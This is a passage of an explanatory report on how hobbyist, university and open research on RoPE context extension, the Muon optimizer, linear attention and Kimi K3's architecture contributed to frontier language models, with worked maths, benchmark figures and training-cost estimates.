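kaiokendev and bloc97 needed LLaMA's weights to stretch its window, because they had to change how the model computed its angles and then measure the effect. They could not have done this with a model available only through a company's website. They needed little else, and bloc97's test used just an unmodified LLaMA and 40 long prompts. Seger and colleagues would class stretching an existing model's window as integration progress, but in this case the work also led to a technique for making new models. A frontier lab later built one of these methods into a new model with 117 billion parameters.

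Meta's parallel discovery weakens the case for the hobbyists. If kaiokendev had posted nothing, position interpolation would have appeared at about the same time, with better evidence. Meta also raised RoPE's base to 1,000,000 in its Code Llama models, which came out shortly before *YaRN*. Peng and colleagues count this as bloc97's method, while Meta called it "adjusted base frequency". Meta may have read the Reddit post or found the idea independently. Anthropic already had a 100,000-token context, and open groups were trying to keep up, as the AI podcast Latent Space recounts. So the hobbyists probably saved the leading labs little time in 2023, and their main contribution was to make the methods public and cheap.

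OpenAI's choice of YaRN two years later is some evidence that the labs had nothing much better. But anyone can inspect the design of an open-weight model, so a company with a better secret method might prefer to use a public one there. gpt-oss was also not OpenAI's strongest model, though the larger version came close to its o4-mini on coding and tool use.

The case for RoPE itself is stronger. It came from a small company, no large lab is known to have been close to developing it, and models using the competing methods of the time learned more slowly. Still, the field would have lost only a limited amount without it, since EleutherAI measured an advantage of only 10–20% over Google's existing method.

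People who do informal work can easily lose credit for it. Chen and colleagues cited kaiokendev, and Peng and colleagues cited each Reddit post by its author's pseudonym, but *LongRoPE2* credits the NTK method to the forum, "LocalLLaMA". When a company picks up an unsigned idea from a forum, there may be no record of where it came from, so citation counts will tend to miss such contributions.

RoPE is still standard. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern Transformers for language, images and 3D data. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) describes YaRN as widely adopted. Its examples are Alibaba's Qwen models and Olmo 3, which Ai2 pretrained with YaRN, and they all predate 2026. Nobody outside the frontier labs can say which of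 this year's closed models use YaRN.

Mehta and colleagues also found that switching YaRN on only when the model runs, a common practice, does little for reasoning. On questions that require combining three facts from texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, it raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 20.7% to 21.2%. Fine-tuning with YaRN on shorter texts raised accuracy to 81.3%. When they also gave the training tokens random positions from a longer range, much as kaiokendev had tried without success in 2023, accuracy reached 90.3%. They could afford to test this only on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

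## Muon: a training method from a public speed contest

Muon is an optimizer, so it changes how a model learns. Keller Jordan introduced it in October 2024, during a public race to train a small language model as fast as possible. Testing a new optimizer, unlike testing FlashAttention, takes a large training run, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI did one for Muon.

### What AdamW does

After each batch of text, the program computes a gradient, which measures, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer moves each weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the distance. One batch of text is a noisy sample, so most optimizers follow a running average of recent gradients, called momentum.

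AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also adapts the step to each weight. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give its rule, where w is a single weight:

w′ = w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

Here m is the running average of the gradient, v is the running average of its square, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps for weights with small gradients about as large as the steps for other weights. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight a little.

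### What Muon does differently

AdamW treats the weights as one long list, but most of them belong to matrices. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and the singular values in Σ measure how strongly M acts in each direction. Jordan saw that a few directions usually dominate the momentum matrix, so ordinary updates barely change the network in the other directions. Muon replaces each of this matrix's singular values with roughly 1, which leaves approximately UVᵀ. Jordan guessed that the weak directions matter for learning.

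Take a gradient matrix with singular values of 10 and 0.1:

M = [5.05 4.95; 4.95 5.05]

The strong direction changes both inputs together, and the weak one changes them in opposite ways. On the first step of training, m/√v is 1 for every positive entry, so AdamW's update is a matrix of four ones, which has no weak direction. UVᵀ is [1 0; 0 1], which acts equally in both directions.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead divides M by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and then applies a Newton–Schulz step five times:

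X′ = 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

Each step leaves the directions alone and turns every singular value x into 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 10 | 0.1 |
| After division | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| Step 1 | 0.701 | 0.034 |
| Step 2 | 1.114 | 0.118 |
| Step 3 | 0.721 | 0.400 |
| Step 4 | 1.090 | 1.093 |
| Step 5 | 0.696 | 0.699 |

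Two values that differed by a factor of 100 are now almost equal. Both are closer to 0.7 than to 1, but a higher learning rate compensates for a shared scaling factor, and Jordan found that a spread between about 0.7 and 1.1 did no harm. Muon adds the new gradient to 0.95 times the old momentum before the Newton–Schulz steps, then subtracts the result times the learning rate η from the weights, as the blogger calwoo describes in *Muon*.

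Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. It works only on matrices, so AdamW still trains the remaining weights, along with the input and output layers.

### The race to 3.28

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. Training took 90 minutes and cost $20 on eight A100s (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). On eight H100s it took 45 minutes, and Jordan invited everyone to beat that time in a contest that became known as the NanoGPT speedrun.

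*RWKV-7*, an ecosyste.ms catalogue entry for a spin-off project, lists the contest's rules as of November 2024. Entrants could not change the data, could use no more than 124 million parameters per token, and had to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model had not seen. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of a random choice among 27 tokens. Everything else was "fair game". Entrants published their code and training logs, so the next person could start from the latest record.

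| Date | Record | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 min | Newer architecture, better learning rate |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 10 November 2024 | 7.2 min | Eight more records, two of them from better versions of Muon |
| January 2025 | About 3 min | Many small changes |
| Autumn 2025 | About 2 min 20 s | Many small changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 s | A correction to attention |
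| By October 2026 | 39.9 s | Lower precision, a large lookup table and others |

Karpathy paid about $73 for three hours on eight H100s (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, the first run in the table would cost $18 and the May 2026 run 54 cents, so even students can afford dozens of attempts.

Three Yale students set the May 2026 record as a class project. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), written by one of them, describes a couple of dozen failed or inconclusive experiments before one that worked. The successful change removed the part of each attention output that repeated the token's own value, and let every head learn how much to remove. This saved 0.6 seconds, and the students ran it ten times to check that the gain was not luck. Contestants also used inventions from the last two sections. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists a change that included FlashAttention-3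 and saved 4.8 seconds, and another that used YaRN during training and saved 3.6.

Jordan saw the contest as a way to fix a common problem in optimizer research, where researchers tune their own method carefully, compare it with a poorly tuned AdamW and report a large gain. Neal, a blogger who has written about later improvements to Muon, quotes him as saying about new optimizers, "I only trust speedruns." In the speedrun, a new method has to beat the previous record, and anyone who could tune AdamW to match Muon could take the record by switching back. Muon was still in the record program in May 2026.

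This is good evidence about small models and short runs. Some methods can't win such a race, even if they work well elsewhere. The Yale students tried four optimizers that need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, but their whole run lasted only about that long. *Dion* (2025), which introduces a rival to Muon, calculates that Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained for about a million steps.

The latest times are also less informative about training large models. In October 2026 Brunborg reported a 6.7-second run. The program builds a table from 37 billion tokens of text, looks up which words usually follow the last few, and gives the model the most common ones as hints. Much of the gain comes from text the small model had no time to train on, whereas a frontier model has already trained on trillions of tokens.

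### Where the idea came from

In 2018, Google researchers published Shampoo, a relative of Muon that needs more computation. Without its running averages, Shampoo's update for a gradient G is (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) · G · (GᵀG)^(−1/4), which equals UVᵀ. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed this out in 2024, suggested calculating it with Newton–Schulz steps, and sent Jordan a draft of their paper. Jordan's group applied momentum before the Newton–Schulz steps, found coefficients that need only five of them, and showed that 16-bit arithmetic was precise enough. They had worked out many of these details in an earlier speed contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Yuchen Jin supplied most of the H100 time and tested larger models.

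The central idea was older still. David Carlson and colleagues equalised the singular values of gradients in 2015. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried something close to Muon in 2022, but a well-tuned standard optimizer beat it. Companies therefore had some reason to neglect the approach until 2024, when a version appeared that took little compute and had a public result others could check within an hour.

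### Moonshot's test at scale

Jordan's collaborators soon used the speedrun's recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program, according to ecosyste.ms. Muon accounted for the smaller part of that saving, since training the same model took 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW.

Moonshot used Muon at a much larger scale in early 2025 to train Moonlight. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, so each token uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters. *MuonAll* (2025), a later paper on fine-tuning with Muon, reports that Moonlight was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 10^23 FLOP, or 80,000 times as much as a speedrun record of late 2024.

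Moonshot added AdamW's weight decay to Muon and rescaled the update for each matrix. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the entries of UVᵀ have a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices would get smaller steps. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2 · √max(A, B), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 for every matrix, close to the size of AdamW's own updates. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, the typical entry is 1/64 and the factor is 12.8. PyTorch, which now includes Muon, offers this rule as an option and notes that it lets developers reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW. This matters to companies because searching for new settings on a large model is expensive.

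Lingle, in *AdamW or Muon?*, reports Moonshot's headline result as a compute-equivalent gain of about two over AdamW.

Moonshot then used Muon to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025, which has a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At this size, Moonshot met a new problem in which some attention scores kept growing during training, which can make the loss jump or the run fail. The speed contest was unlikely to reveal this problem because its runs train a model of 124 million parameters for only a few minutes. Moonshot fixed it by scaling down the query and key weights of any attention head whose scores pass a limit. *muon muonclip* (chizkidd, 2026) describes the combined method, MuonClip, as Moonshot's improvement on Jordan's design.

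Splitting Muon's work among thousands of chips was also hard. AdamW handles each weight separately, so every chip can update its own share. Muon has to multiply whole matrices, which developers usually divide among many chips. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation for a model like Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. According to *Dion*, this figure assumes no duplicated work, whereas in the existing program many chips would repeat the same calculation.

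According to *Dion3* (2026), a successor to that paper, Moonshot avoided most of this overhead partly by luck. The software of the time stored the optimizer's data in long unbroken blocks, which kept most matrices whole, but later releases dropped that arrangement. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small matrices, because its experts are small, and Moonshot's way of dividing the model spread Muon's work evenly. A company with a different architecture would have had more trouble. *Dion3* aims to make Muon efficient without these conditions.

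### Do the gains shrink as models grow?

Wen and colleagues at Stanford set out to test new optimizers fairly. They compared AdamW and ten others on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They used 20 to 160 tokens of training text per parameter, one to eight times the amount usually considered optimal for a fixed amount of compute. For models up to 520 million parameters, they tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and they extrapolated the settings for the largest model. The hardware was equivalent to about 12 H100s.

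Jordan's complaint about weak baselines turned out to be justified. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training of a 100-million-parameter model twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimizers. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and the others that work on whole matrices were about 1.3 times faster for models of up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters with the most training text. With that much text, two older matrix methods, Kron and SOAP, overtook Muon.

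These figures are based on tokens used, not training time. Matrix methods can make each step up to 10% slower, which would cancel a 1.1-fold gain, although Muon's overhead should be much lower in a well-configured run. Wen and colleagues also note that Moonshot measured its twofold gain at only 20 tokens per parameter, the setting that favours Muon most.

Muon did worse in a concurrent study by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, where two refinements of AdamW beat it. Wen and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size, the number of tokens the model reads before each update. Semenov's group used 20,000 to 100,000 tokens in its most carefully tuned tests, while Wen's group used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favour optimizers that average more.

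Tests on larger models suggest that Muon could still be useful for a frontier model despite this decline. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and the other with 72 billion (8 billion active). The largest run used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, some 35 times as much as the largest run by Wen and colleagues. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size, and its results kept improving with larger batches while AdamW's did not. Larger batches let a developer use more chips at once, so Muon has a practical advantage that a comparison by tokens alone would not show.

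The new results are benchmark scores, which don't measure how much compute Muon saves. The gain at the frontier could be anywhere from slightly over 1x to Moonshot's figure of 2x, and it probably depends on batch size and architecture. Even a 1.1x gain would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run.

### Who uses it, and who hires its inventors

Besides Kimi K2, Neal lists GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, among the large models trained with Muon. Both are open-weight models released in 2025 by companies near the frontier. The leading American labs rarely disclose their optimizers, so outsiders can only guess whether this year's strongest closed models use Muon.

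OpenAI hired Jordan soon after Muon appeared. The lab gained the person who knew the method best, whether or not it now trains with Muon. This is the slow route from open research to the frontier that Seger and colleagues described. Something similar happened at Moonshot, where Jianlin Su, the inventor of RoPE, wrote the public account of why the company chose Muon, as chizkidd mentions. Jordan has kept the speedrun going, and checked the Yale students' record in 2026.

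OpenAI also uses the speedrun to test its models' research ability, as Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes. By April 2026 it was running a public contest of its own, called Parameter Golf. In the main category, entrants have ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model that fits into 16 megabytes, and the model that predicts text best wins. *Record* (2026), an April entry, used 590 seconds and 15.9 megabytes.

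In *The Muon Optimizer*, Segal counted 736 entries that named their optimizer, 623 of which used some form of Muon. Entrants can copy each other's code, so these were not 623 independent choices. Such a contest gives OpenAI a cheap way to see what hundreds of outsiders would try, and probably to find people to hire. Outsiders can also learn from the public leaderboard. The Yale students found the attention correction behind their record among the techniques that had scored well there.

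## Linear attention: an alternative kept alive in universities

FlashAttention speeds up full attention without changing its result. Linear attention replaces the calculation with one that needs less computation but gives a different result, which for years was worse. University researchers kept working on it anyway. By late 2026, Nvidia, Alibaba and Moonshot had all built large models that use linear attention, or a close relative, in place of most of the full attention.

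### A memory that stops growing

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with every token, and the model reads all of it to produce the next token. With d = 128, each token adds 128 numbers for its key and 128 for its value in each head. After a million tokens, that is 256 million numbers per head, which fill 512 MB at two bytes each. Many models share keys and values among heads or compress them, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

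Linear attention drops the exponential from the attention formula. The output for token t is then a plain sum over the tokens so far, Σ v(j) · (k(j) · q(t)). The same query appears in every term, so it can come outside the sum:

S(t) = S(t − 1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

o(t) = S(t) q(t)

Here the state S is a 128 × 128 matrix. The program adds each new token to the state and discards the token's key and value. The state holds 16,384 numbers whether the text has ten tokens or a million. At a million tokens, full attention stores 15,625 times as many. The computation per token also stays constant, so a text ten times as long takes ten times the computation, instead of a hundred times with full attention.

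State-space models come from control theory, where engineers describe a system by a state that changes at each step according to a linear rule. They turned out to be closely related to linear attention. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) write the state-space model Mamba-2 as the formula above, except that the old state is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step.

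### Overwriting and forgetting

Plain linear attention can only add to S. If keys have two entries and values have one, S is a row of two numbers. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives S = [3 7]. If a later token stores 5 under (1, 0), S becomes [8 7], and a query of (1, 0) returns 8, which is neither the old value nor the new one.

The delta rule, which dates from 1960, fixes this. The program looks up what the state currently returns for the new key and writes only the difference between that and the new value:

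S(t) = S(t − 1) + β(t) · (v(t) − S(t − 1) k(t)) · k(t)ᵀ

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly to write. With β = 1, the old reading is 3, the difference is 2, and S becomes [5 7].

This corrects one association at a time, which is too slow when a text changes subject and most of the state is out of date. A gate, α, shrinks the whole state before each write. The two together make the gated delta rule:

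S(t) = α(t) · S(t − 1) · (I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ) + β(t) v(t) k(t)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and keys have length one. In the example, α = 0.5 gives S = [5 3.5], so the new value is exact and the unrelated one has faded by half. The network computes α and β afresh from each token, and training teaches it when to forget.

### From S4 to Gated DeltaNet

Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues, most of them at Swiss research institutes, published linear attention for Transformers in 2020. The next year Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber, at the IDSIA institute in Lugano, added the delta rule to linear attention, and their design became known as DeltaNet. Also in 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford released the state-space model S4. It was the first model to solve Path-X, the image test on which Dao and colleagues later evaluated FlashAttention.

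S4's state faded at fixed rates. In Mamba (2023), Gu and Tri Dao, the first author of FlashAttention, let the rate depend on the token. Mamba-2 (2024) was simpler and faster. Gated DeltaNet then combined Mamba-2's gate with DeltaNet's rule. Yang, of MIT, did that work as an intern at Nvidia, which employed both co-authors, so by then this line of research was no longer purely academic.

| Design | Where the authors worked | Largest language model |
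|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (2021) | IDSIA | Under 100 million parameters |
| S4 (2021) | Stanford | About 250 million |
| Mamba (2023) | Carnegie Mellon, Princeton | 2.8 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet (2024) | MIT, Nvidia | 1.3 billion |

Yang and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, close to Barnett's estimate for the first FlashAttention experiments. They trained ten designs this way for a fair comparison, and all ten together used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run.

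Shared code made such comparisons practical. Yang and Yu Zhang started Flash Linear Attention, an open library with fast versions of many of these layers. A researcher can use it to swap one layer for another without changing the rest of the model.

### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. DeltaNet is a good example of an idea that lost out this way. Each update of its state depends on the one before, so a straightforward program processes one token at a time and leaves a GPU, which is built to multiply large matrices, mostly idle. Yang and colleagues blame this inefficiency for the limited interest in DeltaNet after 2021.

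In 2024 a group led by Yang found a way round it:

1. The program cuts the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens.
2. It combines all the updates within a chunk into a few matrix multiplications, with the help of a 1985 method from numerical linear algebra.
3. It passes only the final state on to the next chunk.

A text of a million tokens then takes about 16,000 steps in sequence instead of a million.

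Full attention still had better software. In a speed test on one H100, Yang and colleagues found a standard Transformer fastest at 2,000 tokens, which they attributed to FlashAttention-2. Outside research had therefore improved full attention as well as linear attention, and Dao had worked on both. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Alibaba's engineers later wrote code for Gated DeltaNet that runs two to three times faster than the shared library's in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass. Earlier tests that used the library's code had therefore understated how fast the design could run.

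### Exact recall

Linear attention was held back by limited memory as well as by bad luck with hardware. A 128 × 128 state can hold at most 128 perpendicular keys, and beyond that the stored values start to interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues hid one item in a text of about 4,000 tokens and asked each model to repeat that item.

| Correct answers at about 4,000 tokens | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
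|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler | 99.0% | 65.4% | 91.4% |
| Number in ordinary essays | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| Long random code in essays | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

DeltaNet retrieves information well until real prose fills its state with information it cannot clear. Mamba-2 can clear its state, but it also loses the passkey. Combining the two models' rules improves retrieval a lot, but the combined model still loses most of the long codes.

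Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6 on six tests of finding facts in real documents, while an ordinary Transformer averaged 37.0. Two hybrids, which mixed fixed-state layers with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens, scored 39.0 and 40.1. But the window and the test documents were both 2,000 tokens long, so the attention layers could cover the whole text. The results show that mixing helps, but they don't show whether a short window is enough for a long text.

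Companies have mostly chosen to keep some full attention. Commonly, three of every four layers use linear attention, with a fixed state, and the fourth uses full attention and keeps a complete cache. This cuts the memory needed for a long text by nearly 75%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, tested several ratios at Moonshot. Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 5.65 with three linear layers for each full one, 5.66 with one, 5.70 with seven and 5.77 with full attention throughout. These differences are small, so the case for three to one rests as much on efficiency as on quality. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says three teams reached this ratio independently, although Alibaba had announced its own a month before Moonshot did.

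The linear layers in hybrid models save memory, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that they also help build the query that the full-attention layers use for the lookup.

### What companies measured

The cleanest evidence comes from companies that trained matching models with different types of attention. Alibaba's Qwen team trained three with 25 billion parameters each, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 over nine benchmarks, a sliding-window hybrid 51.2 and full attention 49.9. The Gated DeltaNet model beat full attention on every benchmark except one of the two coding tests.

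Moonshot's comparison used 1.4 trillion training tokens and models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its new layer, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each of a head's 128 channels its own forgetting rate, whereas Gated DeltaNet uses one rate per head. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, the Kimi Linear hybrid scored 51.0 and full attention 47.2. On long texts, *Kimi Linear* reports averages of 54.5 for the new hybrid, 52.2 for full attention and 51.2 for a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet. The university design, Gated DeltaNet, was meant for long texts but fell slightly behind full attention on them, and Moonshot's refined version 
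scored higher than both.

The two companies disagree about RoPE. Although its inventor, Jianlin Su, co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot removed RoPE from the full-attention layers and got better results on long texts. The Qwen team kept it because, after post-training, models without it more often failed to stop writing. That fault did not appear in pretraining, so a university group testing only pretrained models would have missed it.

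Most of the advertised gains are in speed. The claims appear in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* announcement, *Kimi Linear*, and Nvidia's reports *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

| Model | Parameters (active) | Fixed-state layers | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 80 billion (3) | Gated DeltaNet | Over 10 times Qwen3-32B beyond 32,000 tokens |
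| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | 48 billion (3) | Kimi Delta Attention | Up to 6 times full attention at 1 million tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, December 2025 | 30 billion (3) | Mamba-2 | 3.3 times Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | 550 billion (55) | Mamba-2 | 5 times other leading open models |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, October 2026 | 120 billion (12) | Mamba-2 | 2.3 times Qwen3.5 |

Only the Kimi Linear figure is a like-for-like comparison. Qwen3-32B uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3-Next uses 3 billion. Alibaba also says that Qwen3-Next took 9.3% as much compute to train, but it has about a tenth of the active parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. Those two differences alone would cut the arithmetic to about 4% of Qwen3-32B's, so the training saving is not evidence for linear attention. Qwen3.5 is itself a hybrid,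 so a good deal of Nvidia's latest figure must come from other things, such as lower-precision arithmetic.

Nvidia's results do show that the design works at scale. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1,300 times the compute of the largest run in the original Mamba work, and reports that the model is as accurate as other leading open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers in its published configuration. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls Kimi K3 essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear.

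### MiniMax turns back

MiniMax, another Chinese company, adopted linear attention before Alibaba or Moonshot. Its hybrid model, *MiniMax-M1*, completed reinforcement learning in three weeks on 512 chips, which cost $534,700 to rent. In October 2025 its next model, M2, went back to full attention in every layer.

Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The company's earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", which require a model to combine several facts. The team found a measure that tracked the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether the measure would remain reliable for still larger models. Sun also describes problems with the software that serves models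 to users, another case of the hardware lottery. Linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic. It also made it harder to reuse the cache when two conversations begin with the same text, which services do to save money. Reuse is easy when the cache has a separate entry for each token, but linear attention's fixed state blends all the tokens together, so the software has to save copies of the state as it processes the text.

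MiniMax (2025) posted a version of this explanation on Hugging Face on 30 October, the day Moonshot published *Kimi Linear*. The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies tested different designs. MiniMax had used Lightning Attention, whose state fades at fixed rates and has no delta rule, and had kept only one full-attention layer in eight. Moonshot used a newer rule and twice the proportion of full-attention layers. However, MiniMax saw the problem only at large scale, and Moonshot's matched models, with just 3 billion active parameters, may have been too small to show it. Kimi K3 shows that a very large hybrid can be a strong model, but it has no full-attention version to compare it with, so nobody can say whether the hybrid design weakened its reasoning, or by how much.

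tscholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected to readers who took the post as the death of efficient attention. The objection came from someone whose team was betting on hybrids, but it was fair, since Sun had written that MiniMax was still working on the problem. By May 2026 the company was preparing M3 with sparse attention, VentureBeat reported. Sparse attention calculates exact scores for a selected part of the text, so it is a different way to save computation. Moonshot, for its part, dealt with the caching problem by writing code for vLLM, an open program for serving models, as Kimi's announcement of K3 mentions.

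### Did universities keep the line alive?

Universities did most of the research on linear attention up to 2023, but large companies also worked on it. Microsoft researchers published RetNet in 2023 and Samba in 2024, Google DeepMind published Griffin in 2024, and the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention, the same year. Universities spent longer than companies pursuing fixed-state models while full attention was plainly better and no product justified the effort.

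The delta rule is the best evidence that variety in research is valuable. It was slow on GPUs and did only moderately well on real text, so companies had good reason not to pursue it, and it went three years without a practical training method. The parts of the eventual design also came from groups with different interests: memory in neural networks at IDSIA, long signals at Stanford, and fast GPU programs at MIT. The final step, combining gating with the delta rule, depended less on any one group. RWKV-7, from an open project led by the independent developer Bo Peng, used a similar combination at about the same time as Gated DeltaNet, so somebody would soon have taken that step anyway.

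This example was also chosen because it succeeded. Researchers proposed dozens of forms of attention that need less compute in these years, and most were never used in a large model, so one success is weak evidence of how useful unusual ideas are on average.

People and ideas now move both ways between universities and companies. Yu Zhang, the co-creator of the shared library, is the first author of *Kimi Linear*, and Songlin Yang is another author. Li (2026), in *Why Do Kimi and DeepSeek Appear in the Same Model Architecture Diagram?*, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash uses a layer type taken from Kimi in 34 of its 45 layers. *Complex KDA* (2026), an academic project, studies and extends Kimi's design using public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. But convincing tests need more and more compute. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares three kinds of layer in hybrids with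 31.6 billion parameters, and each training run takes about seven times as much compute as one of the 2024 runs.

It is unknown whether the strongest closed models use any of this. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 mix full attention with sliding windows and have no linear-attention layers, but both date from 2025 and neither was its maker's best model. A closed model that handles a million tokens at a low price might be a hybrid, use sparse attention, or just run on more chips.

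## Kimi K3: open weights with company money behind them

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that scaled up both Muon and linear attention, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and accepts texts of up to a million tokens. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on an index of general ability, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.9 and 58.9, and the next open-weight model scored 51.1. These scores put K3 near the frontier, though Moonshot admitted in its announcement that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two closed models. How much credit outside groups deserve depends on where K3's parts came from and who paid to put them together.

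### Where the parts came from

| Part of K3 | Who developed it | What Moonshot did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-rule attention | IDSIA, then MIT and Nvidia | Gave every channel its own forgetting rate |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and collaborators | Updated each attention head separately |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | Used it in the 24 full-attention layers |
| Gate on the attention output | Alibaba's Qwen team and university researchers | Added it to latent attention |
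| Shared experts | DeepSeek | Put two in each layer, up from one in K2 |
| Latent experts | Nvidia | Added a step that keeps values in range |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot | Its own design |
| Quantile Balancing | Jianlin Su, at Moonshot | Its own design, improving on DeepSeek's |

Outside groups started the first two lines of research in the table, and both are central to K3. Most of K3's attention layers are linear, and it was trained with a version of Muon. Most of the other parts came from companies.

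DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the KV cache. With ordinary attention, a layer with K3's 96 heads would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each head, or 24,576 numbers per token. Latent attention instead stores one compressed list of 576 numbers, from which each head rebuilds its own keys and values. The gate can turn down a head's output when that output isn't useful, which is another way to address the attention sinks described in the StreamingLLM paper. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in the gate's original tests, the share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

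Attention Residuals change how layers pass information to one another. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and later layers have trouble picking out what an early layer contributed. K3 lets each layer choose among the earlier outputs. The input to layer l is

h(l) = Σ α(i, l) · v(i)

where v(i) is the output of earlier layer i, and α(i, l) is a share computed with softmax from v(i) and a query that layer l has learned. To limit traffic between chips, K3 groups its layers into blocks and applies the formula to the blocks' outputs. SemiAnalysis's primer on Kimi K3 gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, and Raschka puts the cost at about 4% more for training and 2% more for running the model.

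Quantile Balancing spreads tokens evenly among experts, the small networks that process tokens in a mixture-of-experts model. K3 has 896 experts in each expert layer and sends each token to the 16 with the highest scores. Without balancing, a few experts would get most of the tokens and the rest would learn little. DeepSeek's method adds a bias to each expert's score, lowering the bias by a fixed amount when the expert gets too many tokens and raising it when the expert gets too few. Su's Quantile Balancing calculates the bias directly.

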